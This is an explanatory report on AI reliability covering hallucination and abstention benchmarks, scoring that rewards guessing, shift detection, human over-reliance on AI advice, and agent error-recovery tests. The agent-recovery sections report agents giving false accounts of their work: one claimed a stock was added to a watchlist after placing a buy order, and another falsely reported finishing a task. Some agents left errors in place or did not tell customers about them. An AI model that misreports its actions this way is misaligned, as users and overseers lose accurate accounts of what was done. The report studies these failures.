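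The main metric was recall, the share of these questions on which a model abstained. It ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on a medical dataset. Models from the same family with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) did about equally well. Precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, was generally high, so the models' main problem was answering when they should have abstained.

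Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models with the non-reasoning models they were built from. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average. When one of the reasoning models, s1.1, was allowed to reason for longer, its accuracy rose but its abstention stayed flat or fell. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

The models' written reasoning often included doubts that were missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models register internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. So the models have at least some of the information needed for a warning. A prompt describing when to abstain raised recall without much loss of precision, although Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it fixes the underlying weakness.

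The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures may not hold for their successors. The grading also relied on a small language model that classified 88% of a human-checked sample correctly. That accuracy is too low for ranking models with similar scores, but grading errors can't explain a recall near zero.

### Factual questions and the latest scores

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the company Artificial Analysis, offers newer results. It asks factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and its net score is

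100 · (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions.

The benchmark does not penalize declining to answer. It also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, a group that includes partial answers and refusals.

When the *AA-Omniscience* (2025) benchmark launched in November 2025, GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, 39%. Of the questions they didn't answer correctly, GPT-5 gave a wrong answer to 81% and Grok 4 to 64%, rather than declining. These hallucination rates amount to about 49 and 39 wrong answers per 100 questions. Only three leading models scored above zero, the score a program would get for refusing every question.

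Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (October 2026) ranks Gemini 4 Carbon first with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Version 1.1 removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so an easier test is unlikely to explain the progress since 2025.

The ranking by accuracy is different. Fable 5.1 leads with 68%, and its net score implies about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions. Carbon's 11% hallucination rate and net score together imply roughly 59 right answers and 5 wrong ones, with the rest partial or unanswered. Carbon therefore gives about nine fewer right answers than Fable and 17 fewer wrong ones. That makes Carbon the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. Fable may be more useful to someone who checks every answer anyway.

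The hallucination rate is misleading unless it is reported with accuracy. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%, but is not in the top three on net score, so it can't have answered more than about 48% of the questions correctly. In an earlier edition of the ranking, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, as having the lowest rate, 1%. A model can get a rate that low by declining to answer nearly every question it doesn't know the answer to, even if it knows very little.

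### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues attribute hallucinations, which they define as plausible falsehoods, to both how language models learn and how people test them. During initial training, a model learns patterns in a large body of text. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern. They predict that if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this initial training, even if the text contains no errors.

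Later training could teach the model to say that it doesn't know. But most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a model can only gain by guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded this way. Developers who optimise for these scores reward a model for guessing instead of admitting that it doesn't know.

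Suppose two models answer the same 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. On the other 300, one model abstains while the other guesses and gets 60 right. Ordinary accuracy is 70% for the first and 76% for the second, although the second also gave 240 wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model a confidence target t and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns 1 point and an abstention 0. If the probability of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

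p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t).

The expected score from answering is positive when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, or p > t, so answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9. At t = 0 there is no penalty, and the score is ordinary accuracy. At t = 0.75, the model that abstained gets 700 points and the one that guessed gets 760 − 3 × 240 = 40.

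Stating the target in the question matters because no single level of caution suits every use. A model that followed the instruction would answer more questions at t = 0.5 than at t = 0.9, and an evaluator could check this without asking the model to give its confidence as a number. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration, and it has proved hard to train. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that an earlier method failed to make models behave differently at different targets, and proposes a new method.

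The mathematics of the incentive is hard to dispute, but how much hallucination it causes is less clear, because the argument doesn't measure what would happen if benchmarks changed. *AbstentionBench* offers some support, because it found that abstention fell after a training stage that rewarded answers a program could verify as correct. But this result comes from one family of models, and the stage may have changed other things too.

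A more practical objection is that the penalty only works if confidence is accurate. If the system whose accuracy fell to 70% while its confidence stayed at 92% had that same confidence on every question, it would answer everything at t = 0.9. Before the shift, it would score 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points per question. Afterwards, it would score 0.7 − 0.3 × 9 = −2, which is much worse than not answering. Changing the scoring may discourage a model from answering when its confidence is low, but it doesn't help a model that can't detect unfamiliar inputs.

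Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that the right penalty for an error depends on the harm it would do, which varies between applications, so any standard set of targets is somewhat arbitrary. They add that scoring answers only as right, wrong or "I don't know" gives a small slip the same penalty as a dangerous falsehood, and gives no separate credit for a useful clarifying question.

### The cost of abstaining

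OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when uncertain. But abstaining can also withhold right answers, and how many depends on how well the model's confidence separates them from wrong ones. At a confidence threshold of 90%, V withholds 160 right answers to avoid 240 wrong ones, whereas U can avoid its 300 wrong answers only by withholding all 700 right ones.

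The best threshold also depends on what happens to the cases the system hands to staff. Suppose a wrong action wastes 60 minutes and handing over a case takes h minutes. Handing over loses less time on average when 60 · (1 − p) > h, where p is the agent's confidence. If staff can check a case in one minute, the agent should act alone only above 98.3% confidence. If the customer has to repeat the whole problem and loses 15 minutes, the threshold falls to 75%. Abstaining had worse consequences still in the Thai eye clinics, where a rejected photograph could leave a patient without a result.

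The broadband company should count both errors and abstentions by group. If its model abstains mainly on messages that mix two languages, the customers who write them will wait longest.

### Detecting the shift itself

Confidence can stay high on unfamiliar inputs, so it makes sense to monitor the inputs as well. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared methods for detecting a shift in incoming data. The best method in its tests, which doesn't require labels for the new inputs, used a trained classifier to reduce each input to a smaller set of numbers. A two-sample test then checked whether the numbers for old and new inputs could plausibly come from the same distribution.

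They also trained classifiers to distinguish old inputs from new ones. If such a classifier succeeds, something has changed, and people can examine the inputs it most easily identifies as new to see what changed. This approach tended to help in judging whether a shift was harmful. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring*, the 2021 study of lending, uses the same idea to find past applicants who resemble current ones.

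A detected shift may be harmless. If every customer's phone starts adding "Sent from my mobile" to messages, a detector may raise an alarm even though the right queue and the model's answers stay the same. With enough data, even a trivial change becomes statistically significant. The support model is 95% accurate on plain messages and 70% accurate on mixed-language ones, so if the share of mixed-language messages rises from 10% to 11%, overall accuracy falls by only 0.25 percentage points. With 100,000 messages from each period, that rise is about seven standard errors, so a test would almost certainly detect it. With 50 messages from each period, a test would probably miss a rise from 10% to 20%, which would lower accuracy ten times as much.

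A harmful shift can also leave the inputs unchanged, as in the concept shift where the billing team handles router exchanges. Comparing old and new messages cannot reveal such a shift.

The company should treat an alarm as a reason to check some answers by hand. A random sample of 200 labelled messages will usually reveal a fall in accuracy from 92.5% to 80%, since the margin of error is about 6 points either way. The company should also label a small sample at regular intervals when there is no alarm, which is how it would find out about the routers.

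## Can users tell when the system is wrong?

A clerk who has worked with the broadband company's support model for a month knows, even without a confidence score, that it often misroutes messages in two languages. She checks those and accepts the rest. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) call the division between the inputs a system gets right and those it gets wrong its error boundary, and write it as a function f that is true where the system's output is correct and false elsewhere. The clerk has her own version, m(x′), a rule that uses the features she can see, x′, to predict whether the system will be right. Where her rule differs from the real boundary, she either accepts a wrong suggestion (a false accept) or rejects a right one (a false override).

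### How simple the boundary has to be

Bansal and colleagues used a computer game to study how people learn such rules. Players hired online watched objects pass along an assembly line while an AI system called Marvin judged whether each was defective. Players could accept Marvin's judgement or press a button to compute the right answer. Accepting a correct judgement earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16, and computing the answer earned nothing. The defects followed a random rule that players weren't meant to work out, so the only way to score well was to learn when Marvin failed.

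With these payments, accepting is worthwhile if 4p − 16(1 − p) > 0, where p is the probability that Marvin is right, which means p > 0.8. Suppose we replaced Marvin with one of two agents, M or N, that are both 90% accurate. M can fail on any task, while N always fails on the same tenth of them. With M, a player's best strategy is to accept everything, which earns an average of 2 cents a round. With N, a player who has learned which tenth to avoid earns an average of 3.6 cents.

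Players did learn when Marvin was wrong, though sometimes indirectly. One player's Marvin failed on all small circles. She first learned to distrust small red circles, then small blue ones. She made most of her wrong decisions before round 45, by which point she had worked out that colour was irrelevant. Scores were higher when one condition described all the errors ("red and square") than when it took two ("red and square, or small and circle"). Scores generally fell as the number of visible features grew, because there were more possible rules to consider.

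The error boundary also had to be regular. When Marvin failed on 70% or 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and on no others, the share of players who chose correctly rose over time. When it failed on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of those that didn't, the share stayed close to 50%. But accepting an object outside the rule earned only 1 cent on average in that condition, compared with 4 cents in the others, so players may have hesitated partly because they had little to gain.

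Real users face a harder task than these players in some ways. Players learned the result of each decision immediately, while a support clerk may never hear about a message she sent to the wrong queue. But a clerk can read the message and judge the system's answer for herself, which the game gave players no way to do. Bansal and colleagues hired 25 people for each condition and discarded the quarter with the lowest scores to remove careless answers. This may also have removed people who tried and failed to learn.

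### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Evaluators can turn the two kinds of mistake into rates:

over-reliance = wrong suggestions accepted / all wrong suggestions,

under-reliance = right suggestions rejected / all right suggestions.

Suppose two clerks each see 100 suggestions, of which 80 are right. The first accepts 76 of the right ones and 15 of the wrong ones, so her over-reliance is 75% and her under-reliance is 5%. The second accepts all 80 right ones and 11 wrong ones, so her over-reliance is 55% and her under-reliance is 0%. Both accepted 91 suggestions, so a company that recorded only how often staff followed the system would see no difference.

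The formulas don't establish that the system caused the mistake. A clerk may accept a wrong queue because she would have chosen it herself. An evaluator can ask for her answer before showing the suggestion, then count how often she abandons a right answer for a wrong suggestion and how often she keeps a wrong answer despite a right suggestion. But asking first may make her think harder than she would at work. A control group that works without the system avoids this problem, but it shows only the system's average effect, not its effect on each decision.

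### When an update moves the boundary

A mental model describes the version of the system that the user learned from. *Beyond Accuracy* also reports a measure of how well it will carry over to the next version, from related work by Bansal and colleagues. The compatibility score is

C = (inputs that both versions get right) / (inputs that the old version gets right).

Suppose the old support model gets 900 of 1,000 messages right, and its 100 errors are exactly the 100 messages that mix two languages. Staff know this and check all of those. If a check takes one minute and an unnoticed error costs 60, as in the earlier example, the old version costs them 100 minutes. The new version is right on 90 of the mixed messages and 860 of the plain ones, so its accuracy rises from 90% to 95%. Its compatibility score is 860/900, or 0.96. Staff go on checking only the mixed messages, so the 40 new errors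 on plain ones get through. The time lost is

100 × 1 + 40 × 60 = 2,500 minutes.

How far staff can recover from this depends on the new boundary. If all 40 errors are among 50 messages about prepaid contracts, staff can learn to check those too and lose 150 minutes, compared with 100 under the old version. If the errors follow no pattern, the best option is to check all 1,000 messages. With an update that kept every old success and fixed 30 mixed messages, compatibility would be 1.0 and staff would still lose 100 minutes. The update would do no harm, but staff would not benefit from its extra accuracy while they kept checking the mixed messages.

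Bansal and colleagues found the same effect with people. An update that raised accuracy but was not compatible with the old version could lower the team's performance. They suggest penalising new errors during training on inputs where users have learned to trust the system. A score of 0.96 may sound reassuring, so the number of new errors is worth reporting next to it. The score also gives every new error the same weight, even on messages that staff always check.

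An update's compatibility with the previous version matters only if users have a mental model of when the system is wrong, which the update could make outdated. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes users building this mental model over many interactions. Someone who accepts every output from the start would benefit from the more accurate version.

### Easy for people, hard for language models

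New users have not seen a system fail, but they may expect it to succeed at tasks they find easy. *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable*, published by Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues in *Nature* in 2024, tested that expectation on three families of language models: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the open model BLOOM.

*Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, from Universitat Politècnica de València, reports that the models did worse on tasks that people considered harder but also made mistakes on simple ones, so their answers needed checking at every level of difficulty. The more recent models had improved mainly on hard tasks, which widened the mismatch between their performance and what people expect. They were also much more likely to give a wrong answer when they could have declined, and they didn't decline more often as tasks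 got harder. People who checked the answers could recognise hard tasks but still often accepted wrong answers to them, even though they could say "I'm not sure".

"Unreliable" doesn't necessarily mean less accurate here, because a model that guesses instead of declining to answer can give more right answers and also more wrong ones. Such a model is more useful to anyone who can spot the wrong answers, but the experiment with human checkers suggests that many people can't.

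The particular models tested are now outdated. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures from o1-mini, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, but they call these examples anecdotal. No one seems to have published a full repeat of the experiment on the leading models of 2026, though newer studies cover parts of it.

The finding about declining to answer no longer fits every model, since the newest Gemini models rarely gave a wrong answer on AA-Omniscience when they lacked the right one. Mistakes on easy questions have lasted longer, and *Humanity's First Exam* reports them in leading models.

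*The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, compares what models and people find difficult, using three human judgements on each item. Models generally did better on items that more of the judgements got right, but the pattern was less clear for small models. One of these, GEITje 7B Ultra, solved 5% of the items that all three judgements missed and 25% of those that all three got right. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 items that all three missed, and the researchers found no single reason for this when they inspected those items. A person's sense of difficulty would have been a poor guide on those items, though it would have led to needless checking rather than missed errors.

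The opposite mismatch, in which a system fails at something people find easy, is more dangerous because people are unlikely to check answers to questions that look easy. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) gives examples from puzzles that require words to satisfy rules about their letters. More than 80% of human solvers found some common words, such as "data" and "papa", that the models missed over 92% of the time.

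Reasoning training may make the tasks that models find hard more like the ones people find hard. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) compared people and small models on code deliberately made hard to read. The reasoning models' accuracy on a task correlated with people's, at 0.30 to 0.47, but the accuracy of models tuned for coding or following instructions did not. A correlation of 0.47 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the rankings. The most accurate model was not the one whose difficulties most resembled people's, so choosing a model by accuracy may not give users the most predictable one.

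### Nurses with good and bad advice

People who can't predict where a system will fail might still notice a bad answer when they see one. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, whose definition of brittleness appeared at the start, tested this with nurses. Their method, joint activity testing, gives people AI advice ranging from very good to very misleading and measures how well they do at each level. This produces a degradation curve for the person and the system together, in which the quality of the advice varies instead of the fog.

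*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) is the researchers' own account of an experiment they published in *npj Digital Medicine*. About 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. They did this without AI, with a predicted probability that the patient would need emergency attention, with annotations highlighting relevant data in the patient's vital signs, or with both. Good performance meant high concern for the emergencies and low concern for the other patients.

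Participants separated emergencies from other patients 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading. Suppose that without AI they rated emergencies 3 points higher than other patients on average. A 60% improvement would widen that gap to 4.8 points. A 100% decline would leave no gap, and with a 120% decline, participants would be slightly more worried about the patients who were not in danger.

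The algorithm struggled with some cases that nurses handled easily by themselves. The nurses followed its misleading predictions on these cases instead of correcting them, and lost their advantage. Follow-up analyses suggested that they did not reliably recognise when a prediction was wrong, and that this was not because they made too little effort or chose to leave the judgement to the AI.

An average over all cases would conceal this. Take 60% and 108%, the midpoints of the two ranges, and suppose that one prediction in ten is badly misleading and the rest are very good. The average effect is then

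0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 108 = +43%,

so the tool looks like a clear success although one case in ten goes worse than it would have gone without any help. On the same assumptions, the average stays positive until more than a third of the predictions are misleading. A hospital would want to know about both ends of the curve, since a missed emergency costs more than an unnecessary visit to the bedside.

The experiment does not show how often a real algorithm misleads nurses that badly. Nearly all the participants were students, and they judged records of past patients, whom they couldn't examine. A nurse on a ward may notice something at the bedside that contradicts the algorithm's output, but she may also have less time to think about it. Morey says in Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety critical settings* that the people and the AI together have to "cope with a poor-performing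 AI algorithm", because no algorithm will be perfect.

### Patients who consult a chatbot

A nurse receives the algorithm's advice without having to ask for it, but someone using a chatbot also has to decide what to tell it, so errors can arise before the system answers. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, the experiment in which people using a search engine outperformed people using chatbots.

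Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant medical conditions. Bean and colleagues then assigned 1,298 British adults at random to one of four groups. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines or trusted websites such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses.

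Working alone from the full scenarios, the models named a relevant medical condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the people using the models, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs.

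In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, well below their results when tested alone. One reason is that people left out details at the start, as they did in 16 of 30 sampled conversations. The missing details came up later in only 7 of those 16. The models also made errors. When two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

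Participants also failed to use some of the useful answers the models gave them. On average, the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were right. The participants' final lists averaged 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were right. Picking from the suggestions at random would have got about 34% right, so the participants were barely better than chance at telling the good suggestions from the bad. One explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Exceptions included people who steered the conversation away from the model's mistakes and one who apparently held back a symptom to test its suggestions.

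The comparison may exaggerate the first loss somewhat. An answer counted as right if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, which favours whoever names more conditions. The participants were also not ill, and real symptoms might make people more careful or more anxious. Bean and colleagues collected the data between August and October 2024, so the models are old. The researchers expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but say it is unclear whether people using them would do better.

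Tests without real users would have missed most of this. Bean and colleagues scored the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored over 80% on the questions while the people using it scored under 20% in the experiment. They also repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations and chose the right level of care in 57.3%, better than real people on both.

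The simulation was also poor at identifying which scenarios were difficult for real people. When simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another for choosing the level of care, real people scored only about 2 to 3 points higher. For naming conditions, the simulated and real scores were unrelated. A likely reason is that the simulated patients behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right level of care or none did. Every simulated patient was the same model with the same instructions, whereas real people differ in what they notice, what they mention and which suggestion they believe. The simulated user in the experiments on instructions that arrive in pieces may have the same problem.

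### Do warnings and explanations help?

A warning helps users only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Take system V, which is 70% accurate and gives low confidence to 400 of its 1,000 answers, including 240 of its 300 errors. Suppose that without any warning, staff follow 85% of its answers, right or wrong. The company could add a notice to every answer saying that the system makes mistakes, or it could mark only the low-confidence ones. If the general notice makes staff follow 70% of all answers, and the selective one makes them follow 95% of unmarked answers and 30% of marked ones, the results are:

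| | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 85% | 15% |
| Notice on every answer | 70% | 30% |
| Notice on low-confidence answers | 43% | 20% |

The percentages of answers that staff follow are invented, but the two notices do differ in kind. A general notice can only make people more suspicious of every answer, including the right ones. An experiment that reported only a fall in trust would count both notices as successes.

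A system can warn users selectively only if it can predict its own errors, and the evidence on this is discouraging. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested language models on questions from a graduate economics exam, with and without a red herring (an irrelevant detail that invites a mistake). In a separate conversation, each model rated the difficulty of each question from 1 to 10 without solving it. The ratings identified the very hardest questions, but for the rest, they were barely related to the models' success. The red herring did the most damage on questions that the models had rated easy, so warnings based on these ratings would be missing where users needed them most.

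Adding explanatory annotations to the predictions made no significant difference for the nurses. Annotations alone helped when they were good and misled when they were bad, though both effects were weaker than those of predictions. According to AONL's *Study offers insights on using AI in health care*, performance fell sharply when predictions were inaccurate, even when the accompanying data did not support them. Bansal and colleagues had noted in 2019 that an explanation may describe how a system works without disclosing when it will fail, and that checking the explanation can take as long as doing the task.

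Telling users about the system's doubts might still help. The nurses' large gains with accurate predictions came from seeing only a percentage, so people do respond to numbers when the numbers are good. Neither the nurse study nor the chatbot study varied how much doubt the system expressed, so they don't rule out that a chatbot that said "I can't tell these two conditions apart without knowing when the headache began" would have done better than one that listed both. Such a reply would address the missing information as well as the false confidence. Players in Bansal and colleagues' game could also use a reliable sign of failure once they had found it, which suggests giving users the sign at the start.

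*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers test the system on subgroups of cases and tell users in plain words how well it does on each. At the broadband company, a new clerk would read on her first day that the model often misroutes messages that mix two languages, instead of learning this from a month of mistakes. This works best when a sentence or two can describe where the system fails. The developers would also have to rewrite the description with every update, because staff who followed the old one would check the mixed-language messages and miss the new errors on prepaid contracts.

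## Can an AI agent repair its own mistakes?

Users miss many of a system's errors, so it would help if agents found and repaired their own. In one recorded test, a customer-service agent enabled roaming on the wrong phone line, and the tool reported success because the command was valid. To recover fully, the agent had to notice the mistake, undo it, leave everything else unchanged, tell the customer, and finish the original request. An agent might complete only some of these steps, such as enabling roaming on the right line without ever discovering that the wrong line can now run up charges. A benchmark that checked only whether the customer got roaming would count that as a success.

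### Restarting agents just after an error

The roaming case comes from *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026), which scored these steps separately. The study began with errors that agents had made themselves. Ten open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, made 4,568 attempts at tasks from three existing benchmarks. τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, simulates conversations with customers. BFCL consists of scripted requests that require tool calls, and AppWorld consists of errands across personal apps, such as payment apps.

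A program compared the agents' changes with a reference solution and flagged 1,886 possible errors. Some changes that differ from a reference are still valid, so an AI scan picked out doubtful cases for individual review. The final selection has 129 checkpoints, each a saved copy of the conversation and the environment right after one error.

Before testing any model on the checkpoints, Dokme and colleagues labelled each error by whether anyone could fix it:

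- **Fixable (57).** They restored the checkpoint and carried out a sequence of permitted actions that corrected the error.
- **Unfixable (15).** The environment's code showed that no available operation could produce the correct state.
- **Unknown (57).** They had established neither.

One error labelled unfixable began when a user wanted to add a company's stock to a watchlist. The agent had no watchlist function at that point, so it placed an order to buy a share and told the user that the stock was on the list. The trading system can cancel an order but can't delete its record, and the correct state has no such record. A user might be satisfied with a cancellation and an apology, so "unfixable" can include errors that a user would consider fixed. The results support the labels in one respect, because no model corrected an error labelled unfixable. Models corrected only four of the errors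 labelled unknown.

Each model then resumed from the same checkpoints with four levels of help: none, a one-sentence notice that an earlier action was a mistake, the location of the mistake, or repair guidance. The guidance described what had gone wrong and, where the researchers knew of a fix, how to carry it out. All 12 models ran on the 75 checkpoints from τ²-bench and BFCL, and the ten open-weight models also ran on the 54 from AppWorld, for a total of 5,760 continuations.

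### Scoring the roaming error

A program first checks whether the agent made any change without the consent that company policy requires, and whether the wrong line is back in its correct state at the end. It also compares the agent's final report with the records and runs the original test of task success. If the run passes the checks on consent, correction and the report, an AI judge reads the conversation. The judge checks whether the agent told the customer about the error, made false claims, changed anything protected without permission, and gave the customer what they asked for.

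When GPT-6.1 Sol was told where the roaming error was, it corrected the line, told the customer and achieved a complete recovery in 14 model calls. When given repair guidance to ask before correcting, it also recovered but needed 18 calls. Under the same rules, an agent that corrected both lines without telling the customer would fail. An agent that fixed the error but left the request unfinished, and said so, would get the lower grade of "correction only".

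### Correction is rare, and full recovery is rarer

The percentages of runs that corrected the error and that recovered fully were as follows:

| Help given | GPT-6.1 Sol: corrected | GPT-6.1 Sol: recovered | All models: corrected | All models: recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 16 | 2 | 2 |
| Notice | 21 | 15 | 2 | 2 |
| Location | 27 | 16 | 2 | 2 |
| Repair guidance | 43 | 27 | 11 | 5 |

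GPT-6.1 Sol was the best model, with recovery rates of 16% (12 of 75 checkpoints) and 27% (20 of 75). Without help, the other eleven models together corrected 12 errors in 1,362 runs.

Most models did no better when told which action was wrong, even though they could read that action in the conversation, so failing to detect the mistake can't be the only obstacle. Guidance on how to repair the mistake helped much more, but success with that guidance mainly shows that a model can follow a repair plan.

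Some models acknowledged an error without fixing it. When given repair guidance on the τ²-bench errors with a known fix, gpt-oss-20b acknowledged the mistake in 61% of runs but corrected it in none. In 26% of its runs across all four levels of help, it left the error in place and made another change to the affected item, such as buying data for the wrong phone line. Without guidance, GPT-6.1 Sol told the customer about the error in 74% of runs, while no other model did so in more than 6%.

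Measuring only task success would have missed much of this. In AppWorld, 84 continuations passed the original test, but 40 of them left the error in place, including some with a duplicate payment. In BFCL, 84 runs with repair guidance corrected the error at some point, but 13 of them later undid the correction.

### How much do the low scores depend on the test?

The 75 checkpoints that GPT-6.1 Sol attempted include all 15 with unfixable errors, 23 with no known fix, and 37 with fixable errors. On the fixable ones, it recovered fully in 54% of runs with repair guidance and 32% without it (averaged over the other three levels of help). These rates are better estimates of its ability to repair fixable errors than rates over all 75 checkpoints, though the fixable errors also tended to be simple.

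Ten of the 12 models are open-weight, and the other two come from OpenAI. When Dokme and colleagues ran the 18 fixable τ²-bench cases three times without help, GPT-5.5 corrected the error in none of its 54 runs. GPT-6.1 Sol, the newest model, did so in 27 and recovered fully in 20. The average over all 12 models is therefore a poor guide to how leading agents perform. Both OpenAI models used low reasoning effort in this comparison, and more effort might change their results.

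Most continuations also began with another model's history. That makes the comparison fair, since every model faces the same error, but it doesn't quite test whether an agent repairs its *own* mistakes. An agent might recognise its own way of working more easily, or it might repeat the reasoning that caused the mistake.

The disclosure rule is strict, but it doesn't explain most of the gap between correction and recovery. With repair guidance, agents corrected 54 errors on τ²-bench and recovered fully in 17 of those runs. In 30 others, they left the request unfinished and got the "correction only" grade. Recovery was also rare on BFCL and AppWorld, which have no user to tell. Requiring the agent to explain the error and get the customer's agreement before fixing it would matter more, reducing GPT-6.1 Sol's unaided recoveries in the repeated runs from 20 to nine.

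The AI judge is a smaller concern because it reviewed only customer conversations in which the error had already been corrected. The correction rates come from the recorded state, so errors by the judge can't explain why they are low. The judge was Qwen3-235B, which was also one of the tested models. Two of the researchers checked ten cases, a small sample, and agreed with all 60 of its answers.

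### Faults that announce themselves

Many recovery tests deliberately make a tool fail. These failures are usually obvious, as they were in Rabanser and colleagues' test. But an agent's own mistake is often a valid command with the wrong target, which the tool carries out and reports as successful.

*Hell or High Water* (2025) makes functions unavailable in a benchmark with 830 questions and 4,450 functions. Retrying doesn't help, so the agent has to find another way to get the answer. Agents struggled to do this, even though the failures were obvious.

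Sometimes the announcement is misleading. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, studied operations that succeed on a server whose confirmation then gets lost. If an agent charges a customer and receives a timeout, it can't tell whether the payment went through. A second attempt may charge the customer twice. UndoBench pairs each faulty run with a fault-free run of the same task and calculates

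conditional recovery = (pairs in which both runs succeed) / (pairs in which the fault-free run succeeds).

Conditional recovery is the share of successful fault-free runs whose paired run with a fault also succeeds. It separates an inability to recover from an inability to do the task at all. Two small open-weight models succeeded in 2,406 of 2,880 fault-free runs (84%). They also succeeded in 1,124 of the 2,406 paired runs with a fault, for a conditional recovery rate of 47%. Two newer commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, recovered in only 21% of cases when the software simply retried failed calls.

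These results reflect the tools as much as the models. The software repeated a failed call up to three times, and in five of the 12 workflows the server had no protection against repeats, so duplicates were almost inevitable. When Sah and colleagues enabled every server to recognise a repeated request by its attached key and ignore it, conditional recovery for the two commercial models rose from 33% to 97%. A company with the same problem may gain more by changing its payment tool than by buying a better model.

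Recovery also depends on when the fault occurs. With simple retrying, the commercial models recovered in 78% of cases when the fault occurred before anything had changed, but in none of the four workflows where it occurred halfway through a change. A single "recovery rate" for an agent would therefore depend heavily on which of these faults the tester chose.

*OrchestraBench* (2026) suggests that an error's visibility matters more for recovery than whether someone injected it. The study injected five kinds of failure into a chain of arithmetic tasks and ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on each kind 30 times. The agent recovered from every tool failure by doing the calculation itself. It never recovered from three less visible kinds, including misleading material in its context and conflicting results from other agents, and retrying only delayed detection. However, recovery from tool failures fell from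 100% to 70% when the researchers described the task differently, so the exact rates are fragile.

### Errors that surface many steps later

Computer-use agents operate a desktop through screenshots, a mouse, a keyboard and sometimes a command line. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) introduced GUI-RobustEval, a set of 1,216 cases that test whether such agents notice and repair the kinds of mistakes they make themselves. The cases cover 11 types of error, and agents struggled both to notice the mistakes and to repair them.

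*CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used longer tasks across several applications. In one, a user asked for his usual order from a restaurant chain. The model Kimi-K3 failed to open his order history at step 3, carried on, and falsely reported at step 43 that it had finished. In 602 failures, evidence of the error appeared before the run ended. It appeared a median of 17 steps after the mistake, and in 60% of these failures it appeared only at the final step. The agents could see only their 20 most recent screenshots, so the screen on which the mistake happened was sometimes no longer available to them.

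The researchers restarted six agents from their own failed runs, between 0 and 25 steps after the mistake, without warning them. Claude Opus 4.8, restarted five steps after the mistake, recognised a problem in 44.0% of runs, the highest share recorded, but completed none of those tasks. GPT-5.5 had the best completion rate, 25.5%, even though a task counted as completed if one of three attempts succeeded. Averaged over the six agents, the success rate was 15.6% in runs where the agent recognised the error and 12.2% in runs where it didn't. Agents often identified a problem but left the damaged files or records unchanged, or repaired only some of the consequences.

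These rates probably understate how often agents recover in ordinary use. Hu and colleagues took their cases from failed runs and defined the original mistake as one that the agent had not undone, so mistakes that an agent noticed and fixed at once were excluded. SecondChance avoids much of this bias because it also screened successful runs and saved the state right after the error, whatever the agent did next.

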